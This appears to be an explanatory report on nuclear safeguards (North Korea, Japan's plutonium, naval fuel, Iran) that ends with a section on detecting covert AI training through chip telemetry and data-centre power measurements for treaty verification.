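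Jones (2013) remarks in *What Was the Pu-240 Content of the Plutonium* that the few details released about the 1962 test have caused much of the controversy. The government has not published the plutonium's isotope mix. In 1962 "reactor-grade" could mean anything above 7 percent plutonium-240, and officials only later introduced a category between weapons-grade and reactor-grade. Sceptics therefore argue that the test material may have been closer to weapons-grade than to the plutonium in a modern power station's used fuel. They also point out that no country is known to have built an arsenal from power-station plutonium.

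That last argument is weaker than it looks, because a government that can choose its material will pick the better one. An Energy Department assessment in 1997 concluded that countries with very different levels of skill could all make weapons from reactor-grade plutonium. Isotopic grade probably affects how attractive plutonium is to a weapons programme, but inspectors who relied on it would be assuming that a determined government could not make a weapon from the worse material.

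### One rule for nearly all plutonium

The IAEA sets one significant quantity of plutonium at 8 kilograms, which includes an allowance for losses in processing, and applies the same figure to almost any isotope mix. The exception is plutonium with more than 80 percent plutonium-238, an isotope that engineers use as a heat source in spacecraft. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, makes the same exception in its export rules (*Appendix M to Part 110*).

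The agency does apply stricter rules to separated plutonium than to plutonium still in used fuel. It aims to detect a diversion of used fuel within three months and of separated plutonium within one, because it assumes that a state could turn separated plutonium into weapon parts within weeks. The one-month goal also covers fresh mixed-oxide fuel, or MOX, which combines plutonium with uranium for use in power stations. Ordinary chemistry can separate the two again. For uranium, the rules tighten at 20 percent enrichment.

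Under this rule, a kilogram of plutonium bound for a power station counts the same as one bound for a weapons laboratory. Some proposals for data centres would similarly account for all computing work. The rule requires complete records, and North Korea's were the first to fail a serious test of completeness.

### North Korea's 90 grams

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985, but its safeguards agreement took effect only in April 1992. The next month, the country declared a small reactor at Yongbyon and a building about 180 metres long that it called a radiochemical laboratory. Inspectors recognised the building as an unfinished reprocessing plant. North Korean officials said they had used it once, in 1990, to separate about 90 grams of plutonium from damaged fuel rods.

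Ninety grams is about 1 percent of a significant quantity, and the NPT does not forbid reprocessing. Early in 1992 North Korea had promised South Korea that it would have no reprocessing plant, so the building broke that promise whatever its purpose. But the two Koreas never agreed on inspections to enforce it. The IAEA had to work from North Korea's declaration, and it could check the history given there against the plutonium.

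Inspectors examined the declared plutonium, took samples of waste and wiped surfaces inside the plant. Laboratories could date the plutonium because one of its isotopes, plutonium-241, decays into americium-241 with a half-life of about 14.3 years. Reprocessing removes the americium, so the count starts again from near zero with each separation. After *t* years, ignoring the slow decay of the americium itself:

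*americium-241 atoms ÷ plutonium-241 atoms = 2^(t/14.3) − 1*

Separated plutonium should contain about 5 atoms of americium for every 100 atoms of plutonium-241 after one year, 10 after two and 16 after three. If North Korea had separated all its plutonium in 1990, samples analysed in 1992 should have clustered around 10. The laboratories found several different ages, and the agency concluded that North Korea had reprocessed fuel at least three times, in 1989, 1990 and 1991.

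The isotope mix also indicated that North Korea had not declared all its plutonium. When a plant reprocesses a batch of fuel, nearly all the plutonium goes into the product and a little stays in the waste, and both portions have the same share of plutonium-240. The share in North Korea's waste did not match the share in its declared plutonium. There had to be more plutonium from the fuel that produced the waste, as well as waste from the fuel that produced the declared plutonium, and inspectors had seen neither.

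The samples were strong evidence of what kind of work had been done at Yongbyon and how often, but not of how much plutonium had been separated. A speck on a cloth has the same age and isotope mix whether it came from a few grams or several kilograms. The amount depended on how much fuel North Korea had taken out of the reactor. The reactor had stopped for some weeks in 1989, and American intelligence analysts suspected that the operators had replaced the whole core, which could have yielded enough plutonium for one or two bombs. North Korean officials said they had replaced only a few damaged rods. The samples could not show purpose either, since a country might hide extra reprocessing because it wants a bomb or because it wants its neighbours to wonder whether it has one.

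Waste could have helped to show how much plutonium North Korea had separated, since the volume and composition of reprocessing waste depend on how much fuel went in. US satellite images showed two sites near the plant that looked like waste stores, one of which North Korea had covered with earth and planted with trees. North Korea said they were military sites with no nuclear role and refused to let inspectors examine them properly.

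On 9 February 1993 Hans Blix, then head of the IAEA, formally requested a special inspection of both sites. The agency had never before demanded one from an unwilling state. Later that month the Board looked at the American images and gave North Korea a month to comply. On 12 March North Korea announced that it would leave the NPT. On 1 April the Board found the country in non-compliance and reported it to the UN Security Council because the agency could not verify that no nuclear material had been diverted.

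North Korea suspended its withdrawal that June, and inspectors could still get more evidence from the reactor's fuel rods. Rods become more radioactive and change in composition the longer they stay in a reactor, so measuring selected rods could have shown whether the core was the original one from 1986 or a replacement. In the spring of 1994, North Korea unloaded about 8,000 rods without letting inspectors set aside the ones they needed, and the agency said it had lost the chance to reconstruct the reactor's history. North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Those events make a weapons purpose in 1992 much more likely, but they do not show how much plutonium the country had then.

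### Japan's 44 tonnes

Japan began reprocessing out of fear that the world would run short of cheap uranium. "Breeder" reactors were supposed to solve this by making more plutonium than they burned, but no country has developed one fit for commercial use, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Civilian and Military Characteristics of Plutonium* (2021). Japanese officials now justify reprocessing mainly as a way to use uranium more efficiently and to reduce the volume and toxicity of waste, as the Japan Atomic Energy Commission's *White Paper on Nuclear Energy* explains.

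At the end of 2025 Japan owned about 44.4 tonnes of separated plutonium, most of it in Britain and France, where Japanese power companies had sent used fuel for reprocessing. *The Status Report on Plutonium Management in Japan* (Office for Atomic Energy Policy, 2026) gives the weights below, and the last column shows each weight divided by 8 kilograms.

| Where the plutonium is | Kilograms | Significant quantities, about |
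|---|---|---|
| Reprocessing plants in Japan | 3,781 | 470 |
| Fuel fabrication plant in Japan | 3,907 | 490 |
| Reactors and research sites in Japan | 2,224 | 280 |
| United Kingdom | 21,693 | 2,700 |
| France | 12,788 | 1,600 |

Japan separated no plutonium in 2025 and loaded no fresh plutonium fuel into a reactor. The plutonium stock inside the country still grew by 1.3 tonnes because a shipment of mixed-oxide (MOX) fuel arrived from France for the Takahama power station. Another 201 tonnes of plutonium remain in unreprocessed used fuel.

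Officially, Japan holds no plutonium "without specific purposes", and since 2018 its policy has been to shrink the stock, but its own forecasts make a reduction doubtful in the short run. The Japan Atomic Energy Commission (2026) expects the total to fall to about 43.7 tonnes by March 2027 and then rise to as much as 45.0 tonnes by March 2029, because power companies plan to use no plutonium in the last of those years while a new plant separates up to 1.4 tonnes. The commission calls the increase temporary because plutonium from the new plant will take about four years to reach a power station as fuel. That is a fair explanation of the delay, but a later fall depends on reactors being ready to burn the fuel when it arrives, and only four reactors that use MOX are running.

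The new plant is at Rokkasho, in the north of Japan's main island. Construction began in 1993 and was due to finish in 1997, but the operator, Japan Nuclear Fuel, has postponed completion 27 times, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Faces Tough Road Ahead over N-Fuel Reprocessing Plant* (2026). Faulty equipment caused most of the early delays, and a long safety review after the 2011 Fukushima accident caused the later ones. The official deadline is the end of March 2027, but the governor of the prefecture says the company will "definitely" miss it.

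In June 2026 Japan Nuclear Fuel Limited finished explaining its detailed design to the Nuclear Regulation Authority, more than six months late, and said it needed another three to four months to prepare an amended application (Saitama Shimbun, *再処理審査で原燃説明終了*, 2026). On 7 September the regulator told the company to keep working towards that application (Nuclear Regulation Authority, *日本原燃株式会社 設工認申請の対応状況に係る審議結果*, 2026).

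Under the company's operating plan, Rokkasho would separate its first 0.6 tonnes of plutonium between October 2027 and March 2028, and 3.2 tonnes a year by the financial year 2030 (International Panel on Fissile Materials, *New provisional operation plan for Rokkasho*, 2026). At full design capacity, the plant would separate 6.6 tonnes a year, according to a power company figure cited in *Japan's Rokkasho reprocessing plant, 25 years behind schedule, delayed again* (Takubo and von Hippel, 2023).

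Plutonium is hard to account for precisely in a plant that size. The IAEA assumes a measurement error of about 1 percent for reprocessing plants, which at Rokkasho would be 66 kilograms a year, or eight significant quantities. Annual accounts alone could not reliably reveal the loss of enough plutonium for one bomb. The agency therefore helped design the plant's safeguards during construction, including monitors on tanks and pipes, an on-site laboratory and much more frequent stock-taking. These measures make secret diversion harder but cannot eliminate the measurement uncertainty. The problem is small while the plants are idle, and Japan's reprocessing sites reported 3.2 kilograms unaccounted for in 2025.

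### Why one case caused alarm

Unexplained plutonium alone did not distinguish Japan from North Korea. In 2003 Japan disclosed that its older reprocessing plant at Tokai had produced 206 kilograms less plutonium over 25 years than its operators had expected from the used fuel. The gap was far larger than any that outsiders suspected in North Korea. Officials attributed all but 59 kilograms of it to plutonium lost in waste, radioactive decay and overestimates of what the fuel had contained. The following year the IAEA concluded for the first time that all nuclear material in Japan was in peaceful use.

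The agency could reach that conclusion because its inspectors had access to Tokai throughout and could measure the waste and test each explanation. Japan had also accepted the Additional Protocol in 1999, so inspectors could look for undeclared work elsewhere. In North Korea, the physical evidence contradicted the declaration, and the government then blocked the visits that might have resolved the contradiction.

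Japan also has a more believable civilian use for plutonium, because it has power stations that can burn MOX and North Korea had none. The difference is smaller than this suggests, because the metal cladding on North Korea's fuel corrodes in storage ponds, which gave the country a civilian reason to reprocess the fuel, and Japan has separated plutonium for decades much faster than its reactors could use it.

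Japan's stock is even more reassuring to anyone who thinks isotopic grade matters. Only about two-thirds of the plutonium in Japan consists of the isotopes 239 and 241, which is typical of power-station fuel, whereas North Korea's reactor was well suited to making weapons-grade material. The IAEA makes no allowance for Japan's lower isotopic grade in its accounts.

Alliances also mattered. The Carter administration at first objected to the start of reprocessing at Tokai in 1977, then allowed it within limits. In 1988 the United States gave Japan long-term consent to reprocess American-supplied fuel. For decades it refused similar consent to South Korea, another ally under full safeguards, which had explored a weapons programme in the 1970s. Of the countries that the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation listed as reprocessing fuel in 2021, only Japan had no nuclear weapons.

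Governments less friendly to Tokyo, especially China, have criticised the stockpile. Some Japanese critics object that the public gets less information about it than before. In *Reference Material*, an analysis for the Citizens' Nuclear Information Center in Tokyo, Matsukubo complains that the government now publishes combined figures for plants it used to list separately. Matsukubo expects the data to become more obscure once Rokkasho opens. IAEA inspectors still receive the accounts for each plant.

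The agency most recently concluded, in June 2026, that all of Japan's nuclear material had remained in peaceful activities during 2025, because inspectors had found no sign of diversion or undeclared work. That finding does not guarantee peaceful use in later years. Any member can leave the NPT on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk. If a future Japanese government left, it would already have the separated plutonium.

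## Submarine fuel and weapons design: where nuclear inspectors cannot see purpose

Inspectors in Japan can at least measure the plutonium. Safeguards rules allow a country to put uranium into a warship, where inspectors cannot measure it. Inspectors also have nothing to measure when engineers design a bomb without using nuclear material.

### Paragraph 14

The NPT forbids countries without nuclear weapons from making nuclear explosives, but it does not forbid other military uses of nuclear material, such as submarine reactors. Committee 22, which negotiated INFCIRC/153 for the IAEA's Board, therefore needed a rule for naval fuel. The committee worked from a note by the agency's director general that already contained language on not applying safeguards to such material, according to the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP, 2023). The resulting rule is paragraph 14 of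 INFCIRC/153.

Under paragraph 14, a state must tell the agency about the military activity. The state must make clear that the activity breaks no earlier promise to keep the material in peaceful use, and that nobody will turn the material into a weapon while safeguards are off. The state and the agency then agree on an arrangement that identifies, as far as possible, when safeguards will not apply. The state keeps the agency informed of the total quantity and composition of the unsafeguarded material, and safeguards resume as soon as the material returns to peaceful use.

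The agency has to agree to each arrangement, but only to its timing, procedures and reporting. In the IAEA's text, this agreement "shall not involve any approval or classified knowledge of the military activity". Inspectors would have to take the state's word for how much uranium was in the submarines, how enriched it was and what it was for. The state may lawfully remove this uranium from its declared peaceful use, whereas elsewhere in safeguards such a disappearance is grounds for suspicion.

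Paragraph 14 also sets no limit on enrichment. American and British submarines run on weapons-grade uranium, which holds so much energy that a small reactor can power the newest boats for about thirty years without refuelling. Uranium enriched to 93 percent is a strong sign of weapons work in a country with only civilian reactors, but these navies routinely use it as fuel.

No country has yet used the paragraph. Canada considered buying nuclear submarines in the late 1980s and dropped the idea, so the agency has no earlier arrangement to copy.

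### Australia's and Brazil's negotiations

In September 2021 Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States announced a partnership called AUKUS. Australia intends to replace its six diesel submarines with eight conventionally armed, nuclear-powered ones. It expects to acquire the first from the early 2030s and to receive the first Australian-built boat in the early 2040s. Its partners will supply the reactors for the Australian-built boats as complete, welded units. According to the Australian Permanent Mission to the United Nations, Vienna, a three-way agreement that took effect in January 2025 bars the partners from transferring any nuclear material or equipment until Australia has its arrangement with the IAEA.

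Much of the negotiation concerns what happens before the fuel goes into a submarine and after it comes out. The report on Australia in the IAEA's *Naval nuclear propulsion* (2024) describes talks about advance notice, reporting and checks before the fuel enters the arrangement, about how long the arrangement lasts, and about when safeguards resume. Inspectors have visited a naval base, checked design information at the planned shipyard and taken environmental samples. They will want to know what these places looked like, and what traces they held, before any fuel arrived.

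The two sides met again in Australia in March 2026 and were still consulting on 11 June, according to *Agenda item 11* (2026), a statement by the Australian Permanent Mission. On 10 September the partners told the Board that the arrangement would come before it once Australia and the agency had agreed on one, which they had still not done five years after the announcement.

Brazil is designing and building its own submarine, reactor and fuel, and the plants that make the fuel are already under safeguards. Brazil has a safeguards agreement with Argentina, the IAEA and ABACC, the two countries' joint inspectorate. Article 13 of that agreement provides for "special procedures" while nuclear material is in use for propulsion. In a working paper for an NPT review conference, Brazil describes these as procedures for applying safeguards. Under that wording, inspectors have more of a role than under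 paragraph 14, though how much more depends on the talks.

Brazil opened the talks in December 2021 and sent a proposal the following May, according to the companion report on Brazil, also in the IAEA's *Naval nuclear propulsion* (2024). The agency replied that autumn with ideas for protecting Brazilian secrets while still showing that nobody had diverted the fuel. The talks have concentrated on a prototype reactor on land. Inspectors compare the building with its declared design as construction proceeds, and in September 2024 they tested a way to do this without seeing sensitive parts.

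In *Statement by Minister SHIMIZU Chitaru at the IAEA Board of Governors Meeting*, Shimizu (2025) said on Japan's behalf that the talks had sped up by November 2025, but Brazil and the agency were still working on the procedures. Brazil has long refused the Additional Protocol, and The Rio Times reported that diplomats at the agency had told the newspaper Folha that approval would be difficult unless Brazil accepted it. The protocol matters more in Brazil than in most countries because Brazil enriches uranium, and inspectors would want to rule out a second, undeclared supply. Australia has accepted the protocol and has no enrichment plant, but it will receive uranium that is already weapons-grade.

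### Objections to the submarine programmes

China has repeatedly put AUKUS on the IAEA Board's agenda. Chinese diplomats argue that nuclear-armed states defeat the purpose of the NPT if they give weapons-grade uranium to a country without nuclear weapons, and that all member states should have a say in the safeguards. Tariq Rauf, a former IAEA official, counts South Korea as the third country without nuclear weapons to seek nuclear-powered submarines. In *Addressing the Challenges of Nuclear Submarine Proliferation*, Rauf (2026) writes that the programmes will "exploit critical weaknesses" in the treaty and its safeguards. He expects them to involve several thousand kilograms of uranium, some of it enriched to between 93 and 97.3 percent. By the agency's usual measure, every thousand kilograms at 93 percent is about 37 significant quantities.

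The partners replied to China in the Foreign, Commonwealth & Development Office's *UK Right of Reply on behalf of AUKUS partners IAEA September 2026* (2026). They said that the NPT's drafters foresaw naval propulsion, and that the treaty allows transfers at any enrichment level if they are not for weapons and respect safeguards. They added that every state is entitled to negotiate with the agency in confidence, and called the suggestion that they would bypass the Board "categorically false".

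The partners have the better legal case, since the negotiators wrote paragraph 14 for this kind of use. Diversion would also be difficult in practice. Australia would have to cut open a welded reactor, remove the fuel, which is intensely radioactive once the reactor has run, and extract the uranium in a chemical plant that it does not have and has said it will not build. But the Board's role is still unclear. The partners and the agency say only that the Board will take "appropriate action", which could mean a vote to approve the arrangement or merely a discussion of it.

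The partners have a weaker answer to the worry about precedent. InDepthNews argues that both sets of talks will affect every later country that wants naval reactors. Iran told the agency in 2018 that it had decided to develop naval nuclear propulsion. A government with its own enrichment plants could cite submarines as its reason for enriching uranium to 90 percent, then remove the uranium from safeguards under a procedure that bars the agency from judging the military activity.

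Australia and its partners promise "the highest non-proliferation standard". Yet in *Agenda item 5(d): Naval Nuclear Propulsion*, another statement by the Australian Permanent Mission, they reject a "one size fits all" model because programmes differ. Rejecting a single model is reasonable for the technical measures, but it means strict terms for Australia would not bind the next country.

A limit on enrichment would make it somewhat easier to tell submarine fuel from weapons material. South Korea plans to launch its first nuclear submarine in the mid-2030s, with fuel enriched to below 20 percent, according to The Korea Herald's *IAEA chief welcomes S. Korea's nonproliferation commitment amid nuclear submarine plans* (2026). France already runs its submarines on low-enriched uranium and accepts that it must refuel them. If every country without nuclear weapons did the same, none could use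 a naval programme as an excuse for making weapons-grade uranium. The protection would be partial, because enriching uranium to just under 20 percent takes most of the work needed to reach weapons grade.

### Evidence about Iran's weapons research

A state that wants a bomb also has to design one and fit it to a missile. Much of this work is calculation, testing with conventional explosives and ordinary engineering, so inspectors can account for all of the state's nuclear material while the work goes on. The IAEA's most thorough public attempt to judge such work is its *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues regarding Iran's Nuclear Programme* (2015).

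The agency had suspected since 2002 that military organisations in Iran were doing undisclosed nuclear work. In November 2011 it set out its information in twelve areas, from management and purchasing to missile design. Iran agreed in July 2015 to a timetable for answering the agency's questions, and the agency issued its assessment on 2 December.

Much of the information came from documents and other intelligence that member states had supplied, including papers that the agency called the "alleged studies documentation". Instruments could not verify the claims in this material, so the agency checked whether independent sources agreed about the technical content, the people and organisations involved, and the dates. It found that they agreed, and judged the information "overall, credible".

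Purchasing records were weaker evidence. The agency had indications that Iran had bought, or tried to buy, items useful for developing a bomb. Iranian officials confirmed that Iran had enquired about a high-speed camera, but said that the purpose was conventional and that Iran never bought one. The enquiry alone does not establish what the camera was for.

Iran gave written answers, and its experts met the agency's experts in September and October 2015. The Iranians denied that a coordinated weapons programme had ever existed, but confirmed much of the agency's information about the organisations that had supposedly run it. Inspectors visited two workshops named in the documents and found that the buildings and their capabilities matched the descriptions. This made the documents more believable, but could not show what anyone had made there years before.

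The agency suspected that a building at Parchin, a military site, had housed a chamber for explosives tests, and first asked for access in February 2012. Satellite images then showed extensive work, including changes to the building's walls and roof, the demolition of five other structures and the scraping of the ground nearby. The agency's head, Yukiya Amano, went inside in September 2015 and found no chamber. Iranian officials said the building had always stored chemicals for making explosives.

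Samples from the building contained none of the compounds that long-term storage of that kind would have left. They contained two particles of natural uranium that appeared to be man-made, too few to indicate that anyone had used nuclear material there. The agency concluded that its evidence did not support Iran's account, but it could not prove that the building had been used for weapons work. It also concluded that the alterations had "seriously undermined" its ability to verify.

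### What the agency concluded about Iran

| Question | Finding | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Was there a coordinated effort before the end of 2003? | Yes, work relevant to a nuclear explosive | Several kinds of evidence agreed, but Iran denied it |
| Did work continue after 2003? | Some did, without coordination | Patchier; the computer modelling was "incomplete and fragmented" |
| Did it continue after 2009? | "No credible indications" | The agency found no evidence, which does not prove that no work took place |
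| Did Iran divert nuclear material for this work? | "No credible indications" | Any amount involved would have been within measurement error |

According to the agency, the work had not gone beyond feasibility studies, scientific studies and the acquisition of some relevant skills. The agency's verbs are a fair guide to its confidence. It wrote that it had "verified" that the two workshops existed and "established" that the suspected chamber was not in the Parchin building on the day of the visit, but it used the weaker "assesses" for the history of the programme.

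Part of the uncertainty came from the technology, because the agency found that some of Iran's explosives work had features relevant to a bomb but acknowledged that the same techniques had other uses, including conventional weapons. Some of the computer modelling was harder to explain innocently because it covered arrangements that made sense only for a nuclear device. Iran said nobody in the country had ever done this modelling.

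Amano called the assessment "factual, technically sound and balanced", according to the IAEA. World Nuclear News reported that the Board adopted a resolution on it that December and closed the matter. It reopened after Israeli agents took a large archive of weapons documents from a warehouse in Tehran in 2018 and inspectors later found uranium particles at places Iran had never declared. In May 2025 the agency concluded that some of the old work had used undeclared nuclear material.

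Nuclear verification therefore also depends on documents, intelligence and judgement when inspectors have no material to measure. The agency could still check parts of the story with physical tests, and it eventually changed its conclusions because of the uranium particles, but it needed other evidence to know where to look.

### The dispute over the agency's authority

Governments disagree about whether the IAEA may investigate weapons work that involves no nuclear material. A narrow reading of its authority is based on the first paragraph of INFCIRC/153, under which states accept safeguards on nuclear material "for the exclusive purpose of verifying that such material is not diverted". On this reading, a computer model of a bomb might break the NPT, but inspectors may not investigate it because their task is to account for uranium and plutonium.

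Supporters of a wider reading point to the second paragraph, which gives the agency the right and the obligation to ensure that safeguards cover *all* nuclear material in peaceful activities. A state designing a weapon has a reason to hide material, so inspectors who ignored signs of design work would lose some of their best leads. This is a good argument for letting the agency ask questions, but a weaker one for letting inspectors search any military laboratory or for treating the research itself as a breach of the safeguards agreement.

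The Additional Protocol settled only part of the question. According to the IAEA, it gave the agency legal authority for measures that existing agreements did not cover. The protocol lists research on making and processing nuclear fuel that participating states must declare even if it uses no nuclear material, but it has no similar list for weapons design.

In Iran, the agency could rely on more than the safeguards agreement, because a 2010 UN Security Council resolution had reaffirmed that Iran must give it access without delay to all the sites, equipment, people and documents it requested. Even so, in 2015 Iranian experts declined to discuss some metalworking and some explosives modelling, saying that the metalworking was not for nuclear devices and that the modelling had strong conventional military uses. A government with real military secrets to protect could give these answers, and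 so could one hiding nuclear weapons work.

One section of the 2015 nuclear deal went further than either the safeguards agreement or the protocol by barring Iran from specific kinds of weapons-design work, including computer modelling. But the parties did not specify how inspectors would check compliance. Russia held that the agency had no mandate to do so, and other governments disagreed. In September 2017 Amano said publicly that the agency's tools in this area were limited and asked the parties to clarify what they wanted. They had not resolved the matter when the United States left the deal in May 2018.

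## Experiments that tell AI training from other computing

In Iran, inspectors at least had buildings, documents and a few uranium particles to examine. They might have less evidence when inspecting AI computing. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, a report on a possible US government project to build very advanced AI, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) argued that inspectors in a data centre "would find no physical traces distinguishing between permitted and prohibited computations". The report contrasted this with nuclear facilities, where inspectors can measure enrichment, and called for technology that monitors calculations as they happen.

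The claim holds for an inspector who arrives after the work has finished. Uranium particles can stay on a floor for years, but a chip that trained a model yesterday looks the same as one that answered customers. While a chip is working, however, it draws electric current that changes with the calculation. Hastings-Woodhouse also suggested research into whether energy monitoring could reveal unauthorised training. In 2026 three research teams published tests of related ideas, two using measurements of real chips and one using a simulated data centre.

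### Why training has a rhythm

In each training step, the chips run a batch of examples through the model (the forward pass), work out how each weight should change (the backward pass), and then make the changes (the weight update). Inference needs only forward passes.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026) point out in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* that the backward pass takes about twice as much calculation as the forward pass. Training therefore uses roughly three times as much energy as inference to process the same text. Inspectors do not know how much text the chips have processed, so they cannot apply this ratio directly, but it limits how closely an operator can make training resemble inference.

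The power draw of a large training run also rises and falls in a regular cycle. The operator splits each batch of examples over thousands of chips, and each chip works out adjustments from its share. The chips have to combine their results before any of them can start the next step. They calculate little and draw less power while they exchange data, then all start calculating again together.

Electrical engineers studied this rhythm before arms-control researchers did, because large swings in demand can disturb a power grid. In *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*, Ko and Zhu (2025) built a mathematical model of the swings from published measurements. In their model, the cycle repeats about once a second. The chips calculate for 55 to 80 percent of each cycle, and power falls by about 30 percent for the rest. If a training run draws 100 megawatts at its peak,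 demand falls by about 30 megawatts and recovers roughly every second.

Other engineers report much deeper drops. *EasyRider* (2026), which presents hardware for smoothing the swings, reports swings of 80 to 95 percent of a large cluster's load within a fraction of a second. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) also describes thousands of GPUs (graphics processing units) raising and lowering their demand together, sometimes with faster ripples of 5 to 30 cycles a second. The engineers agree on the pattern but not on its size, and they have few open measurements; Ko and Zhu, for example, had no public data from the newest data centres.

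When servers handle customer requests, their power use varies, but not in sync across servers. Requests arrive at irregular times, and the servers add them to the batch and remove them at every step.

### Readings from inside the chip

Data-centre chips already produce readings of their own operation. Rahman and Tajdari used nine readings from Nvidia GPUs, sampled once a second, including power draw, temperature, memory use, clock speed and how busy the chip is. None of the readings contains the model's weights or the data the chip is processing.

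The two researchers collected these readings from 1,404 runs on nine types of GPU, ranging from a laptop chip to the B200, a recent data-centre chip. Training accounted for 867 runs, 421 of which the researchers disguised as something else. Another 352 runs were inference. The remaining 185 covered other work, such as scientific simulation, cryptocurrency mining and video rendering, as well as idle chips.

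They then fitted a random forest, a program that combines the results of several hundred decision trees, each a series of yes-or-no tests on the readings. Given 30 seconds of readings from runs it had not been fitted to, the program correctly identified whether the chip was training 98.2 percent of the time. It detected 98.9 percent of the training and wrongly flagged 3.1 percent of the other work as training.

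The accuracy figure is real, but it depends on the experiment's mix of work. About three-fifths of the runs were training, far more than inspectors should expect at a site whose operator has promised not to train. If only 10 of every 1,000 half-minute recordings contained training, the program would catch nearly all 10 but would also flag about 30 of the other 990, so three alarms in four would be false.

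When the researchers fitted the program on eight of the nine types of chip and tested it on undisguised work on the ninth, it was right more than 99 percent of the time, whichever type they left out. When they fitted it on only one type, its accuracy on another sometimes fell below 50 percent. An inspectorate would therefore need sample recordings from a variety of chips, though not necessarily from every model it might meet.

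No single number could separate training from other computing. In 101 of 286 non-training set-ups tested on one type of GPU, the measured ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic fell within the range typical of training, so the program had to rely on how the readings changed over time. Enrichment level, by contrast, is a single number that stays the same while inspectors measure it.

These results depend on accurate readings. The chips report through software, and an operator who controls it could send false figures or replay old ones from permitted work. Rahman and Tajdari therefore assume hardware that protects the readings from tampering and signs them on their way to the inspector. Their method is closer to practical use for a cloud company that wants to check its own customers, since the customers do not control the machines.

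An outside meter can provide a partial check. On a desktop computer, the researchers compared the GPU's own power readings with a smart plug's readings at the wall for 49 jobs. For ordinary work, the two rose and fell by almost the same number of watts. Some of the disguised runs also made the computer's main processor work hard, and that extra power showed up at the plug but not in the GPU's readings.

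### A probe on the power cable

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe onto the power cable of a single Nvidia H200 instead of using the chip's own readings. The probe is a flexible loop that senses the magnetic field around a wire. The operator's software cannot alter what it measures, but inspectors would need access to the hardware and some way to stop anyone from tampering with the probe.

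They made 930 ordinary recordings, each five seconds long, at about ten million samples a second. Of these, 680 came from seventeen open models with between 4 and 21 billion weights. They recorded each model ten times during inference and ten times during each of three kinds of training. The other 250 recordings covered 25 kinds of non-AI activity. A random forest sorted the recordings into training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, even for models it had not been fitted to. Labeling every recording "training" would have been 55 percent accurate.

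The weight update was the clearest sign of training. It involves little arithmetic but moves a lot of data between the chip and its memory, so the current briefly becomes quieter, which does not happen during inference.

A fast probe might reveal too much. Gargiulo and Kulp note that other researchers have used physical emissions from chips to recover the design and weights of AI models, and even users' text. A state or company might fear such a probe for the same reason that Vaynman and Volpe expect states to refuse close inspection of AI. But nearly all the useful signal was at low frequencies. When Gargiulo and Kulp cut the sampling rate by a factor of 256, accuracy was still about 95 percent. Inspectors could use a slower instrument, which would probably leak less information, although Gargiulo and Kulp did not measure how much less.

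The main weakness is that all the recordings came from one chip, and a later test suggests that this matters. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) tried two of Gargiulo and Kulp's published detectors on new recordings from the same type of GPU. One detector, fitted only to ordinary recordings, wrongly flagged 2.4 percent of the recordings in which a model was reading users' prompts, but it completely missed one hidden training run. The other, fitted to disguised training as well, caught all three hidden runs but flagged every recording of prompt reading as training.

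Gargiulo and Kulp recorded only the part of inference in which the model reads the prompt, not the part in which it generates its answer one word fragment at a time. Kimpson's test used a much smaller model and a slower sampling rate, so it was not a direct replication. Still, inspectors would also encounter models and equipment that their detector had not been fitted to, and they could not have told from either detector which way it would fail.

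### A meter for the whole building

A treaty inspectorate would find it easier to put one meter on a building's power supply than a probe on every chip. The meter would measure the combined power draw of everything in the building, but synchronised training would be easier to detect in that total than unsynchronised work. If 10,000 chips work in step, their total swing in power is 10,000 times that of one chip. If they vary independently, the total swing is only about 100 times that of one chip, because most of the variations cancel out.

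Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested this idea on simulated data. They adapted Ko and Zhu's model of training and wrote their own model of inference. In each simulation, one main job, either training or inference, accounted for 90 percent of the data centre's AI power, and eight small training and fine-tuning jobs shared the rest. (Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model.) The detector had to classify the main job from five minutes of readings.

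Detecting a perfectly regular beat is easy, but a real training run speeds up and slows down. Every step waits for the slowest chip, so one overheating chip or congested cable can delay thousands of others. The researchers therefore borrowed a tracking method from sonar and from the search for gravitational waves. It cuts the recording into overlapping frames of 16 seconds and measures how far each frequency between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles a second stands out from its neighbours. It then looks for the best path through the frames, where a path may change frequency but pays a penalty for each change:

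*score = (total prominence along the path − penalties for changing frequency) ÷ number of frames*

A steady or slowly drifting beat scores high because one path can follow it throughout. A path through noise has to jump between unrelated peaks. In one example, inference scored 0.73, below the alarm threshold of about 0.91.

The tracker's threshold was set to give false alarms in 1 percent of five-minute windows. At that setting, it detected every undisguised training run in the simulation when the beat was fairly steady, and 96 percent when the beat drifted most. A simpler test that looked for a fixed frequency detected 98 percent of runs with a perfectly steady beat, but only 23 percent when the beat drifted moderately. The tracker needed a meter that took at least two readings a second and averaged each over no more than half a second.

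Most electricity meters are much too slow for this. Smart meters at American businesses typically record use every 15 minutes or every hour, according to *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026). Parshall also analysed faster measurements and reports results broadly consistent with those of Kimpson and colleagues, including at points on the grid further from the building.

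Slow meters may still help inspectors find undeclared sites. Parshall estimates that even a cluster of 16 H100 chips, an older Nvidia model, would draw about 26 kilowatts with its cooling, as much as some twenty American homes. It would draw that power day and night, whereas a typical business averages only about half its peak demand. Inspectors could find a building by its constant load, but they could not tell from the load whether the chips inside were training a model, serving customers or mining cryptocurrency.

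The whole-building result rests on weaker evidence than the two chip studies. The team did not measure a real multi-chip facility, and data-centre owners keep such measurements private. The training half of the simulation draws on published figures, but the team had not checked the inference half against recorded power data. They made the simulated inference noisy to make the test hard, but if real inference has a beat of its own, the 96 percent figure could be far too optimistic. Measurements on a single chip could not settle the question, because a lone chip does not exchange data with others and its beat is only a few watts.

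### When the operator hides the training

An operator who broke a treaty would try to make training look like other computing, so each team disguised some of its training and tested whether its detectors still worked.

| Study | Detection of disguised training | Hardest disguise | Cost to the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
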